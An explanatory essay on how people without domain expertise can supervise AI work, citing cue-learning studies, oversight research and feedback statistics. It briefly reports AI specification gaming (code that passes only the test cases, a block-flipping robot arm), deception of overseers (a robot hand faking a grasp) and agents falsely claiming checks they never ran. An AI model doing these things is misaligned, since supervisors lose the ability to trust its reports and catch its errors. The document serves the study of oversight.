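# Supervising AI without domain expertise: what outcome feedback can and cannot teach

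## What a supervisor without expertise can see, and when

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when its work is wrong or dangerous. In the classic case the overseer knows the work, as when a radiologist checks a program that reads scans. But AI systems now also write software, draft contracts and analyse data for people who couldn't do any of this themselves, and often nobody else checks the work before someone relies on it. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs.

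A novice supervisor is a person who approves, rejects or corrects an AI's work in a field where they could neither do the work nor judge it independently. A homeowner who signs off an electrician's rewiring is in the same position. One natural approach is to watch the results. If the lights stay on, the homeowner trusts the electrician a little more, and if a fuse blows, a little less. How well this can work depends on what the supervisor can see and when.

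### From request to result

A hypothetical gym manager who cannot read code asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own, for a program that adds up what each member owes. Some charges stand, while others have been refunded or cancelled. The task is close to one in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), whose participants had at least basic Python programming skills. The researchers had planted a defect in the agent's code so that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

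When making the request, the manager can see little except their own words and intentions. Once the agent starts work, the manager controls little of what happens. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to build) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to build it). Each instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred, which a manager without expertise could scroll through without understanding.

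Some agents ask permission before individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users do reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, perhaps partly because a plan describes what the user will get, while a command describes what the computer will do. Since August 2026, an automated check has handled the approval of individual actions by default on several of Anthropic's subscription plans, so more of the human checking happens at the end.

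The last stage is inspection, when the manager has the finished program, any test results, the agent's account of what it did, and the chance to try the program out. Each of these may hold a cue, an observable sign that bears on whether the work is sound. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat monitoring as a search for cues that can fail at three points: the cue may be unavailable, the overseer may not notice it, or the overseer may notice it and not know what it means. Novices are especially prone to the third failure. The missing subtraction is visible on the screen, but only to someone who reads Python. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, even a few participants who could read Python ran a test that exposed a defect and did not recognise what it showed.

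The agent's own account of its work is weak evidence, because an AI can write "I checked the refunds" without having checked them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested such false claims on AI reviewers. Each restaurant recommendation came with a step-by-step account of how another AI had arrived at it, and some accounts included a false claim that the AI had checked the requirement the recommendation failed to meet. The reviewers still caught nearly all the errors. But they always had the customer review that revealed the error, in plain English, whereas the gym manager would have to find the error in a line of code.

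Next the manager approves or rejects the work. This is usually the last chance to say no without much trouble, and it may come too late if the agent acts instead of drafting. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of such failures, warns that users may get control back only after consequential actions have begun or finished. For example, the agent may have sent out the bills before the manager reviews them.

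Finally, a result may appear. A member who had a refund gets a bill for the full amount and either complains or pays without noticing. A complaint is outcome feedback, from which the manager learns how the work turned out but not why, like a student who gets a grade on an essay with no comments. The manager now knows that one total was wrong, but not that refunds were the cause, let alone what in the agent's output could have revealed the problem.

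Inspecting work and learning from its results are therefore different jobs, even when the same person does both. The manager can stop this month's bills by inspecting them, but the complaint can at best improve next month's inspection, and only if the manager can work out from it what to look for. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between real-time oversight, which means stopping or changing single outputs before they do harm, and systemic oversight, which means reviewing many cases to redesign or retrain the system. A novice who relies on outcomes is trying to learn from the results of past outputs how to stop the next bad one before it does harm.

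### Errors that show and errors that don't

How much inspection can reveal depends on the kind of error. A visible failure has an outward sign, such as a failed test or a crash. A silent defect passes the available checks and gives no outward sign, like a smoke alarm whose test button still beeps when the sensor is dead. The billing program's defect was silent because the checks that participants had to run covered only basic functions.

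Passing checks are weaker evidence than they look, particularly when an AI wrote the checks. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), AI agents wrote programs and checks meant to report failures, and in four of five domains the checks missed at least half of the failures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 170 confirmed cases in which AI agents' work passed tests despite containing security flaws. The collection proves that such flaws exist, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are because it includes only flawed work.

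*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one AI system in daily use, is more encouraging for novices. The system had 4,286 automated tests, which kept passing during most of its silent failures. People looking at the product as a user would found more of these failures than any other method did. This requires no programming, but it does require knowing what the product should do. The people looking also ran the system, so the study was hardly a test of novices.

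The billing defect is similar. If a user enters one charge and an equal refund, the balance should be zero, but the faulty program shows the full charge. Anyone who has kept accounts could think of that test and understand the result. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not have revealed the defect, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge.

Some errors are specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which the AI satisfies the stated measure of success but not the purpose behind it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of a student who copies the homework answers and learns nothing. In one of their AI examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes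 cases like this, where the scoring rule itself rewards the wrong thing, from cases where the rule is reasonable but the AI exploits a bug or omission in its surroundings to skip the task. A coding agent told to make the tests pass might write a program that gives the right totals only for the test cases. A novice will have trouble noticing this, because the stated measure is often the only part of the work they can read.

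An AI deceives its supervisor when it causes a false belief in a way that serves the AI's objective. A seller who winds back a car's mileage counter does the same to a buyer. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand, trained on human judgements, that hovered between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object. The definition does not require intent, so this counts as deception even if the hand did not understand what it was doing. Deception gives the supervisor misleading evidence, whereas any evidence left by an ordinary mistake is incidental.

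### What the novice doesn't know, and what they do

Saying that a supervisor "lacks expertise" can mean any of three things. The supervisor may not know the field, may not know how AI systems can fail (for example, by citing articles that do not exist), or may be unclear about their own goals.

In practice, a supervisor usually has only one of the first two. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that organisations typically give the job either to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to people trained in detecting AI failures. Using AI a lot is probably no substitute for either. Among the 36 participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, those who rated their Python skills higher resolved more of the silent defects, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The sample is small, so these results are only suggestive.

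A novice may be the best available judge of the goals. The gym manager, for example, knows best whether a member with a full refund should owe anything. Anthropic's measure of expertise reflects this. It rated expertise task by task, so an accountant who has never used Python but states exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task. Sessions rated novice met the strictest standard of success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or above. But that standard relied on signs such as passing tests and the user's confirmation, so a session that ended with a silent defect and a satisfied user would have counted as a success. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about who notices hidden errors.

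A supervisor can also have goals without being able to state them. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes the non-expert as someone who "has intentions but is a weak supervisor". It separates a specification gap (the user leaves out things that matter) from a verification gap (the user cannot check what comes back). If the manager never mentions refunds, the program may meet the request exactly and still bill people wrongly.

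### Counting what gets through

Three rates describe how well a supervisor inspects outputs. The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that the supervisor flags. The miss rate is the share they approve, so the two add up to 100%. (Some AI papers call the miss rate the false positive rate, because they count an approval as the positive result.) The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the supervisor flags.

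The people who receive the bills care about something else: how much of the approved work is flawed. That also depends on how much was flawed to begin with. Write *b* for the share of all outputs that are flawed, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. Then:

flawed share of approved work = *b*(1 − *c*) / (*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

The top line counts the flawed work that slips through, and the bottom line adds the sound work that the supervisor rightly approves. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. (Measured catch rates vary widely from task to task.)

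| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Flawed work approved | Sound work approved | Flawed share of approvals | Judgements that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (approves everything) | 0% | 100 | 900 | 10% | 90% |
| 40% | 10% | 60 | 810 | 6.9% | 85% |
| 80% | 10% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% | 89% |
| 80% | 50% | 20 | 450 | 4.3% | 53% |

The last column shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether anyone is supervising. The supervisor who approves everything without looking is right more often than the one who catches 80% of the flaws, because most of the work is sound.

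A high catch rate is not enough by itself. Someone who flags one output in ten at random has a catch rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and the approved work is as flawed as before. Inspection improves the approved work only to the extent that the supervisor flags flawed work more readily than sound work. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, separates sensitivity (how well someone tells the two apart) from the criterion (how much doubt they need before they reject). Chen and colleagues found that the criterion can move a long way by itself in AI reviewers. As the stories attached to the recommendations grew more detailed, the most affected model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, with no loss in the reviewers' ability to catch errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same point about people: two designs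 for an AI aid can produce equal performance but quite different patterns of error.

An approval can also affect the AI's future work. In the usual form of training from human feedback, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes it, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then adjust the AI so that its outputs score well with the reward model. If people prefer flawed work because it looks good, the AI can learn to produce more of it.

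### Can outcomes raise the catch rate?

The question is whether seeing repeated outcomes can help a novice catch more errors when inspecting work, before the outcome is known and harm occurs. The improvement also has to come without a matching rise in false alarms. A manager who rejects every billing program after one bad outcome will catch every faulty one, but will also reject the ones that work.

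In the figures above, a supervisor with a 40% catch rate approves 870 outputs, 60 of them flawed. Even if all 60 flaws come to light, which is a generous assumption, it is unclear whether 60 bad results among 810 good ones could move the supervisor's catch rate towards 80%. Bowman and colleagues designed their experiments so that experts catch the non-experts' mistakes, which avoids waiting for consequences in the outside world, but a novice working alone has only those consequences to learn from.

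Managers constantly supervise people who know more than they do, which gives some reason for hope. In *Supervising unreliable experts*, the blogger yondonfu argues that such managers pick up "good enough" knowledge of the field as they go. But the methods yondonfu credits for this include peer reviews, red-team exercises (in which colleagues deliberately try to break the work) and retrospectives, and in all of these someone who knows the field explains what went wrong.

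## What people learn from being told the result

Psychologists have studied a simplified version of the gym manager's problem since the 1950s. In a cue-learning experiment, a person looks at several cues, estimates a hidden value from them, sees the true value, and then moves on to the next case. *When Half Right is not Half Bad* (Klayman, 1988) gives an example in which the hidden value is one third of cue A, plus two thirds of cue B, plus cue C, plus a random number. Participants don't see this formula and have to work out the weight of each cue from the results. Because of the random number, even the perfect rule will usually miss by a little.

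This task is easier than the manager's job in most ways. The researcher lays out the cues, shows the true value right after each estimate, and usually applies the same formula to every case. If people can learn from results alone, they should be able to do it here.

### Cards with a number on the back

In 1965 the psychologists Todd and Hammond asked 72 students at the University of Colorado to estimate the number on the back of each of a set of cards. The students had three cues, which were the size of a circle, the position of a line across it, and the position of a pointer on its edge. One group got outcome feedback, meaning they were told the correct number. Students in a second group were shown how heavily they relied on each cue compared with how well that cue predicted the number. A third group got both kinds of feedback. According to Holzworth (1999), in *Annotated Bibliography of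 Cue Probability Learning Studies*, the comparison helped more than outcome feedback, and getting both helped no more than the comparison alone.

The comparison contained two kinds of information, and either could have produced its effect. Cognitive feedback is information about which cues people relied on in their past judgements. Task information is about which cues predict the value they are judging, and how strongly. Someone learning to pick ripe melons gets outcome feedback by cutting them open, cognitive feedback from a friend who notices that they always judge by colour, and task information from a greengrocer who says that smell matters more.

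Holzworth describes two other experiments that suggest people predict better when they are told how well each cue predicts the result. In 1965 Newton asked people to predict school grades from four cues. Their accuracy improved significantly in the three conditions where they learned how well each cue predicted grades. In 1973 Nystedt and Magnusson had 12 people predict the achievement of 30 students from five test scores. Knowing how well each test predicted achievement helped them substantially, but seeing which tests they had relied on did not improve their predictions further.

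Twelve judges is a tiny sample, but a plausible reason for the result is that people may already know which cues they use. In another experiment from 1973, by Brehmer and Qvarnström, 60 students diagnosed patients with a made-up disease. They could report quite accurately how much weight they gave each symptom, although they couldn't work out the best weights from experience. *Learning in a changing environment* also reports that participants had good insight into what they had learned.

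Seeing results can even make people perform worse. Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973; also summarised by Holzworth) gave 30 students either the result after every trial, information about the task, or both. Seeing the results impeded performance. Hammond and Summers had suggested a mechanism a year earlier, when they distinguished between knowing a good rule and applying it consistently. Since the hidden value is partly random, someone with the right rule will still miss. If they adjust the rule after each miss, they are reacting to chance and no longer applying the right rule consistently.

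In a 1973 experiment with 30 students, Connolly and Miklausich made the outcome feedback less reliable. The students' judgements got worse, mainly because they applied their rules less consistently. This fits the explanation above, but an experiment this small is better evidence that outcome feedback can do harm than that it usually does.

### The lens model equation

Researchers separate knowledge from consistency with the lens model equation, which Tucker published in 1964. The name comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's model of how people judge things they can't observe directly. The first step is to fit two weighted sums of the cues, one that predicts the true values as well as possible and another that predicts the person's estimates as well as possible. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, then express the person's accuracy as:

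*r* = *G* · *Re* · *Rs* + *C* · √(1 − *Re*²) · √(1 − *Rs*²)

All five symbols are correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation.

- *r* is accuracy, the correlation between the person's estimates and the true values.
- *Re* is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the true values and the weighted sum that best predicts them.
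- *Rs* is the person's consistency, the correlation between their estimates and the weighted sum that best describes those estimates.
- *G* is matching, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the person weights the cues roughly as they deserve.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for example, the person picks up on a real cue that the researcher left out.

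The equation follows from splitting both the true values and the estimates into a part that the cues account for and a remainder. Because the split is made by regression, neither remainder correlates with any weighted sum of the cues. The overall correlation therefore has only two terms, the first from pairing the two cue-based parts and the second from pairing the two remainders.

Suppose the manager now works for a chain of gyms, receives a separate billing program for each gym, and tries to predict how many wrong bills each program will produce. Two cues matter. One is how many kinds of charge the program handles, which anyone can count. The other is how many places in the code discard an error without reporting it, which only a programmer can see. If the cues are uncorrelated with each other and correlate 0.48 and 0.64 with the number of wrong bills, then *Re* = √(0.48² + 0.64²) = 0.8.

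A programmer who weights both cues correctly has a *G* of 1. If the programmer's consistency is 0.9 and *C* is 0, accuracy is 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The manager overlooks the code and goes only by the number of charge types, which lowers *G* to 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. With the same consistency, the manager's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.43. Perfect consistency would raise it only to 0.48, so the manager needs the other cue to do better.

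A correlation can be converted into a catch rate under some assumptions. Suppose that the estimates and the true values follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*, and that each supervisor rejects the half of the programs they expect to be worst. They then catch a share of the truly worse half equal to 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. This is 76% for the programmer and 64% for the manager, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their false alarm rates are 24% and 36%.

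The overlooked cue also affects what the manager can learn from the results. The number of charge types accounts for 23% of the variation in wrong bills (0.48 squared), and more than half of the remaining 77% comes from the discarded errors in the code. The results reflect those errors, but the manager can't separate their effect from random variation, so the whole 77% looks like luck.

### The average over 259 tasks

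Karelaia and Hogarth pooled studies that reported the terms of this equation. Their 2007 working paper covers 78 papers from 1954 to 2006, with 259 environments (a task under one set of conditions) and nearly 320,000 judgements. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers and also concludes that task information is the most effective kind of feedback. The detailed figures below come from the working paper.

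Average accuracy was 0.55. Average predictability was 0.79, which is roughly the accuracy that a perfectly consistent person with the right weights would have reached. So people did fairly well but could have done much better. Average matching was 0.81 and average consistency was 0.80, so inconsistency lowered accuracy about as much as wrong weights did.

For the environments that tracked learning, Karelaia and Hogarth compared the first block of trials with the last. Over an average of 103 trials, accuracy rose by 0.18 from a starting level of 0.41. On the same assumptions as in the billing example, that would take a supervisor's catch rate from about 63% to 70%. This is real progress, though it took about a hundred cases. Whether outcome feedback produced it is another matter, as their figures for each type of feedback suggest:

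| Feedback | What the person finds out | Accuracy in first block | Average gain | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.33 | 0.26 | 10 |
| Outcome feedback | The true value | 0.44 | 0.15 | 99 |
| Cognitive feedback | Which cues their own judgements relied on | 0.34 | 0.21 | 25 |
| Task information | Which cues really predict the value | 0.23 | 0.29 | 33 |

People who got no feedback improved more on average than people who saw the results, but the averages aren't a reliable comparison because only ten environments had no feedback, some environments combined several kinds, and the groups that started lowest had the most room to improve. Adding each group's average gain to its starting level puts every group between 0.52 and 0.59.

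Karelaia and Hogarth therefore ran regressions that controlled for the starting level, the number of cues and other features of the tasks. They found no evidence that outcome feedback or cognitive feedback improved performance. Task information raised the product of *G* and *Rs*, the part of accuracy that depends on the person, by an extra 0.08 to 0.12 depending on the method, but it had no statistically significant effect in the same regressions on accuracy itself.

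So the meta-analysis is less decisive than its headline result suggests. It compares different tasks set up by different researchers, who may well have offered task information where they expected people to struggle. The experiments by Todd and Hammond and by Newton are smaller, but they varied the feedback within a single task, so they are probably better evidence that task information helps.

### Where results do teach

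Other evidence suggests that people can learn from being told the result. In 1965 Peterson, Hammond and Summers had 57 people judge 200 cases using three cues. Holzworth reports that their estimates correlated about 0.73 with the true values, while the best possible rule would have reached 0.83. People ranked the cues correctly but weighted them a little too evenly, at about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21 instead of the ideal 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

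The same researchers ran another experiment with 29 nurses, who ranked three cues correctly within the first 20 trials. Halfway through, the researchers reversed the cues' weights, and within about 60 trials the nurses had reversed their ranking too. The nurses presumably learned from the results, since general knowledge is unlikely to have suggested first one ranking and then its opposite.

The nurses learned quickly, and learning that fast may partly explain why Karelaia and Hogarth found so little improvement. They measured improvement from the first block of trials onwards, so anything people learned within that block counted as starting ability. Consistent with this, the outcome feedback group had the highest starting level of any group. The meta-analysis may therefore understate what people learn from results early on, when they are finding out roughly which of a few cues matter.

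Outcome feedback also seems to suit simple tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier work in which it helped people in tasks with two cues but not in complex, uncertain tasks. In their own data, average matching was 0.88 in environments with two or three cues and 0.71 in those with more.

Task information doesn't always help. *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972) tested 972 students. Each student saw a square or a triangle, built from vertical or horizontal bars, and predicted whether a left or a right arrow would follow. Everyone saw the correct arrow after each of the 300 trials. Every 10 or 20 trials, some students also saw a five-second message. Depending on the group, it showed their percentage of correct predictions, the weight they had been giving each cue, how well each cue really predicted the arrow, or both of the last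 two. None of these messages raised the share of correct predictions.

The messages may have left out what the students most needed to know, which was the direction each cue pointed. Castellan explained that a weight of zero meant a useless cue and a weight of one a perfect cue, but a student who learns that shape has a weight of 0.6 still doesn't know whether a square means left or right. In *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009) ran three experiments on tasks of this type and found that extra feedback did help if it let people infer which way a cue pointed. Castellan also mentions a study in which people gained nothing from being given a correlation for a curved relation, but did better with a graph or a description in words.

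Task information therefore has to be in a form the person can use. In the billing example, learning that discarded errors have a weight of 0.64 wouldn't help the manager much unless they could also recognise a discarded error in the code.

### Why results don't reveal the rule

In some experimental tasks people get close to the best possible rule, but in others being told the correct answer a hundred times teaches them little. Brehmer offered an explanation in 1980. People observe cases and results, but not the rule that connects them. Attention alone is not enough to learn the rule, because people have to think of a possible rule themselves before any result can count for or against it.

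Suppose a member complains that a bill is $30 too high. The member had a refund, joined in the middle of the month and shares a family plan. Any of these could have caused the error, as could a typing mistake at the front desk, and the complaint fits all four explanations equally well. A second complaint might rule one out, but only if the manager has already thought of that explanation and remembers the relevant details of both cases.

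Klayman, drawing on Brehmer's work, points out that a wrong prediction in such tasks may be due to a wrong rule or to chance, and that even if the rule is wrong, the result doesn't show how to fix it. Some people blame every wrong prediction on chance and so keep a bad rule. Others expect a good rule to be right nearly every time and drop it after a few misses, which is one of the patterns Brehmer had described. The second mistake is probably more common among people who don't know how the system works, because they are more likely to underestimate the role of chance.

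What people learn from results also depends on which rules occur to them. In experiments where participants had to find some of the cues themselves, Klayman found that almost all their guesses took the form "the more of this, the more of that". They rarely considered that a cue might matter only in combination with another. This is a problem for anyone supervising software, because a program may handle refunds and cancellations correctly on their own but fail when a member has both. A manager looking for a single cause would see refunds go wrong in some months and not in others, and might conclude that refunds had nothing to do with the failures.

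Background knowledge can close this gap when people also see the results. Klayman describes a 1981 experiment by Camerer in which MBA students made predictions about a commodities market where price changes and trading volume worked in combination. Students who saw the results learned the combination when the cues had labels that suggested it. Students who saw results for unlabelled cues didn't learn it, and neither did students who got no results.

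This is the most worrying finding here for a novice supervisor, because a line of code is much like an unlabelled cue to someone who can't read Python. An experienced programmer who hears about the $30 error can think of likely causes and use the next few complaints to choose among them. The manager gets the same complaints but can think of fewer causes to check them against.

Even incorrect knowledge can sometimes help, though. Sniezek gave people data in which temperatures rose with distance north of the equator. Some of them invented convoluted weather theories to explain this, but the group as a whole still learned the relation better than people who saw the same kind of relation between abstract cues. A wrong theory can give people a way to organise and remember what they see. But other studies that Klayman cites found that misleading expectations either didn't help or made learning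 harder, so it would be rash to rely on a novice's wrong theory to help.

### Finding the cues first

In 211 of Karelaia and Hogarth's 259 environments, the researchers gave participants the cues and their values. The gym manager first has to work out which parts of the agent's output are evidence. The laboratory tasks are therefore a poor model of checking AI work in one important respect, because they mostly measure how well people learn to weight cues they already have.

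Some of what the manager looks at will also be irrelevant. In a 1973 experiment by Castellan with 595 students, summarised by Holzworth, adding irrelevant cues made predictions worse, and the effect shrank over 400 trials but didn't disappear. Brehmer found in the same year that when people learned about a weak cue and a strong cue together, the weak cue interfered more with learning the strong one than the other way round. The length and tone of an AI's summary could easily act as weak cues.

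*Cue Discovery in Probabilistic Environments* (Klayman, 1988) provides direct evidence that people can discover cues from results. In the study, 36 students learned to predict the behaviour of a computer-controlled graphic display. Between four and six cues determined what the display did, and Klayman didn't point out several of them. The students used outcome feedback to find some of these, even when the display also contained random error. They did so more effectively when they could design their own experiments instead of only watching.

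Karelaia and Hogarth report something similar. In environments where participants had to infer the values of the cues, and often identify the cues as well, accuracy rose by 0.38, compared with 0.16 where the researchers supplied the values. But there were only 13 environments of the first kind, and participants in them started from a much lower level and had about twice as many trials. So people can learn while searching for cues, but the comparison doesn't establish that searching makes them learn faster.

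This may not fully carry over to the manager. Klayman's students could presumably see every cue on the display before they knew that it mattered, so they only had to connect it with the results. But if a cue means nothing to the person looking at it, as a line of Python means nothing to the manager, that person can't connect it with the results, however many they see.

In real work, cues often overlap, so a person who can't read one may get much of the same information from another. The two cues in the billing example were uncorrelated. If they instead had a correlation of 0.5, because programs with many kinds of charge also tend to discard more errors, and their weights stayed the same, the manager's *G* would rise from 0.6 to about 0.82 without any new skill.

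Overlap may help learning too. Karelaia and Hogarth compared environments where people had a chance to learn with environments where they didn't. When the cues overlapped strongly, the product of *G* and *Rs* was 0.83 with learning and 0.46 without. When the cues were independent, there was almost no difference. The figures for strong overlap come from only 25 environments, so their exact size doesn't mean much. Overlap also helps the manager only if the signs they can read go wrong when the code does. In the billing program, the required checks passed despite the missing subtraction.

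The manager can still experiment, which is what worked best for Klayman's students. If they add a refund to a test bill and the total doesn't drop, the refund is almost certainly the reason, because nothing else changed. A complaint from a real member is much harder to interpret, because members differ in many ways at once. The experiment also gives the manager a cue, what happens to the total when a refund is entered, that they can use on the next program without reading any code.

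## Results that arrive late, selectively or not at all

In a cue-learning experiment, people see the true value straight after each estimate, and the rule behind that value usually stays the same, but the gym manager can't count on either condition.

In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid fever at a very early stage by feeling patients' tongues. His forecasts always came true because his hands were carrying the disease from patient to patient. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) uses this story to illustrate a distinction that the psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced in 2001. Feedback in a kind learning environment is accurate and plentiful, and it links each outcome to the judgement or action behind it, while feedback in a wicked one is poor, misleading or missing.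 *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) adds that feedback in a kind environment is timely, and warns that people in wicked environments can become confident in quite inaccurate responses.

A kind environment can still contain chance. Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting where people learn with the setting where they use what they learned. The environment is kind if the two differ only by random error and wicked if they differ systematically. In a wicked environment, seeing more cases might not help. The gym manager learns from past programs whose results they know, and uses what they learned to judge the next program awaiting approval.

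Outcome feedback can be inadequate for the manager because results come late, failures are rare, rejected work has no results, the cause of a result is unclear, or the AI has changed. Of these problems, only the rarity of failures can be solved with more cases, and the number needed is easy to calculate.

### Late results

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 issues that AI tools had introduced into real software projects. Developers fixed one of them within hours, while an undefined variable in another project lasted 42 days. When the study ended, 22.7% of the issues were still in the code, including some more than nine months old. An issue can therefore last anywhere from hours to most of a year. Many issues of this kind are minor (one was an unused variable), so these figures don't show how long users wait for a serious failure.

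Suppose the manager approves one program each working day and hears about an error in one of them 42 days after approving it. By then they have approved about 30 more programs, any of which may contain the same error. To learn from the complaint what to look for, they also have to remember what the faulty program looked like when they approved it.

Delay also makes recent work look better than it is. If 10% of programs fail but every failure takes two months to appear, programs written in the last two months will show no failures. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that caused them, and suggests that better models and more experienced reviewers may explain a decline in bugs over time. Delay can produce a similar decline, because there has been less time to find bugs in newer code.

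This doesn't mean that AI code is worse than human code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined over 60 million bug fixes. Each of the three AI agents it compared made the change just before a human's bug fix in the same file less often than its share of all changes would predict. Human programmers' bugs can also take months to surface, but a manager who reads code may find them sooner.

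### Rare failures and the rule of three

Suppose the manager has used *n* programs and none has failed. How high could the failure rate still be? If each program fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

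*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The approximation is good for *n* above about 30. At 30 it gives 10%, while the exact answer is 9.5%. The 95% means that a failure rate above the bound would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the true rate lies below the bound, which would also depend on what the manager had reason to believe beforehand.

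The same formula gives the number of cases needed to see a rare fault. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* cases is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That chance reaches 95% when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000.

| Cases observed | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault at least once | Upper bound on the failure rate if no case fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 6% |
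| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

A manager who received one new program a week would need almost 58 years to see 3,000 of them.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers made AI models' tools fail at random, at rates the researchers had chosen. At failure rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000, each run lasted 50 trials, and none of the 90 runs contained a failure. Anyone who saw only one of these runs could not have distinguished the faulty tool from a perfect one.

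Drug safety specialists have the same problem with side effects that don't appear in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require them to use the 3/*n* rule to set an upper limit on the risk. This limit is not an estimate of the risk, and it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Likewise, 50 clean programs can't rule out a fault rate of 6%, but they don't suggest that the rate is that high.

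AI developers can do more than count failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a particular unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can forecast risks for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. But they have to choose the behaviour first, so the method can't forecast faults that nobody has thought of.

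The 3/*n* rule depends on three assumptions, and AI work can break all of them.

If one billing program produces 3,000 bills, these are not 3,000 independent cases, because the same code produced them all. If no member had a refund, the refund code never ran, so the bills don't test it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes a similar point about AI developers' safety tests, some of which repeat a single task many times. It adds that a reported failure rate of 0% means little if the developer doesn't give the number of attempts.

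Dependence matters even more when someone combines several safeguards. Suppose a wrong bill gets out only if three automatic checks all fail, and each check has passed 1,000 tests. The upper bound on each check's failure rate is 0.3%, and multiplying the three bounds gives less than 3 in 100 million. But that assumes the checks fail independently, which is doubtful if the same AI wrote them all. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a formula from 2020 that drops this assumption. For the three checks it gives 3/3,000, or 0.1%, the same bound as passing 3,000 tests of the whole system.

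**The system stays the same.** The clean cases must come from the same system that will do the next piece of work. An update to the AI breaks this assumption, even if the product keeps its name.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reported no harms to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for them. If the manager learns of only a share *s* of failures, a clean record over *n* cases limits only the rate of noticed failures, and the bound on the true rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*s* · *n*). For example, if one wrongly billed member in ten complains, 300 independent bills without a complaint give a bound of 10% instead of 1%. If nobody ever reports a defect, *s* is zero and no number of cases gives a bound.

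### Rejected work has no results

When the manager rejects a program, nobody uses it, so nobody finds out whether it would have worked. In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth used this gap to help explain why people have great confidence in judgements that are often wrong. To know how good their decisions are, the manager would need all four boxes of this table:

| | The program was sound | The program was flawed |
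|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | The manager sees it work | The manager sees it fail, if the failure shows |
| **Rejected** | No result | No result |

The manager needs both boxes in the right-hand column to calculate the catch rate, and both in the left-hand column to calculate the false alarm rate. They can't work out either rate from results. At best, they can learn what share of the approved programs failed.

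That share can be high even when the manager cannot tell sound work from flawed work. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a manager who approves everything sees a success rate of 90%, and so, on average, does a manager who tosses a coin to decide on each program.

A manager with some skill does only slightly better. With a catch rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the success rate is 93%. But the manager doesn't know that the AI is right 90% of the time, so as far as they can tell, they might have no skill and be supervising an AI that is right 93% of the time.

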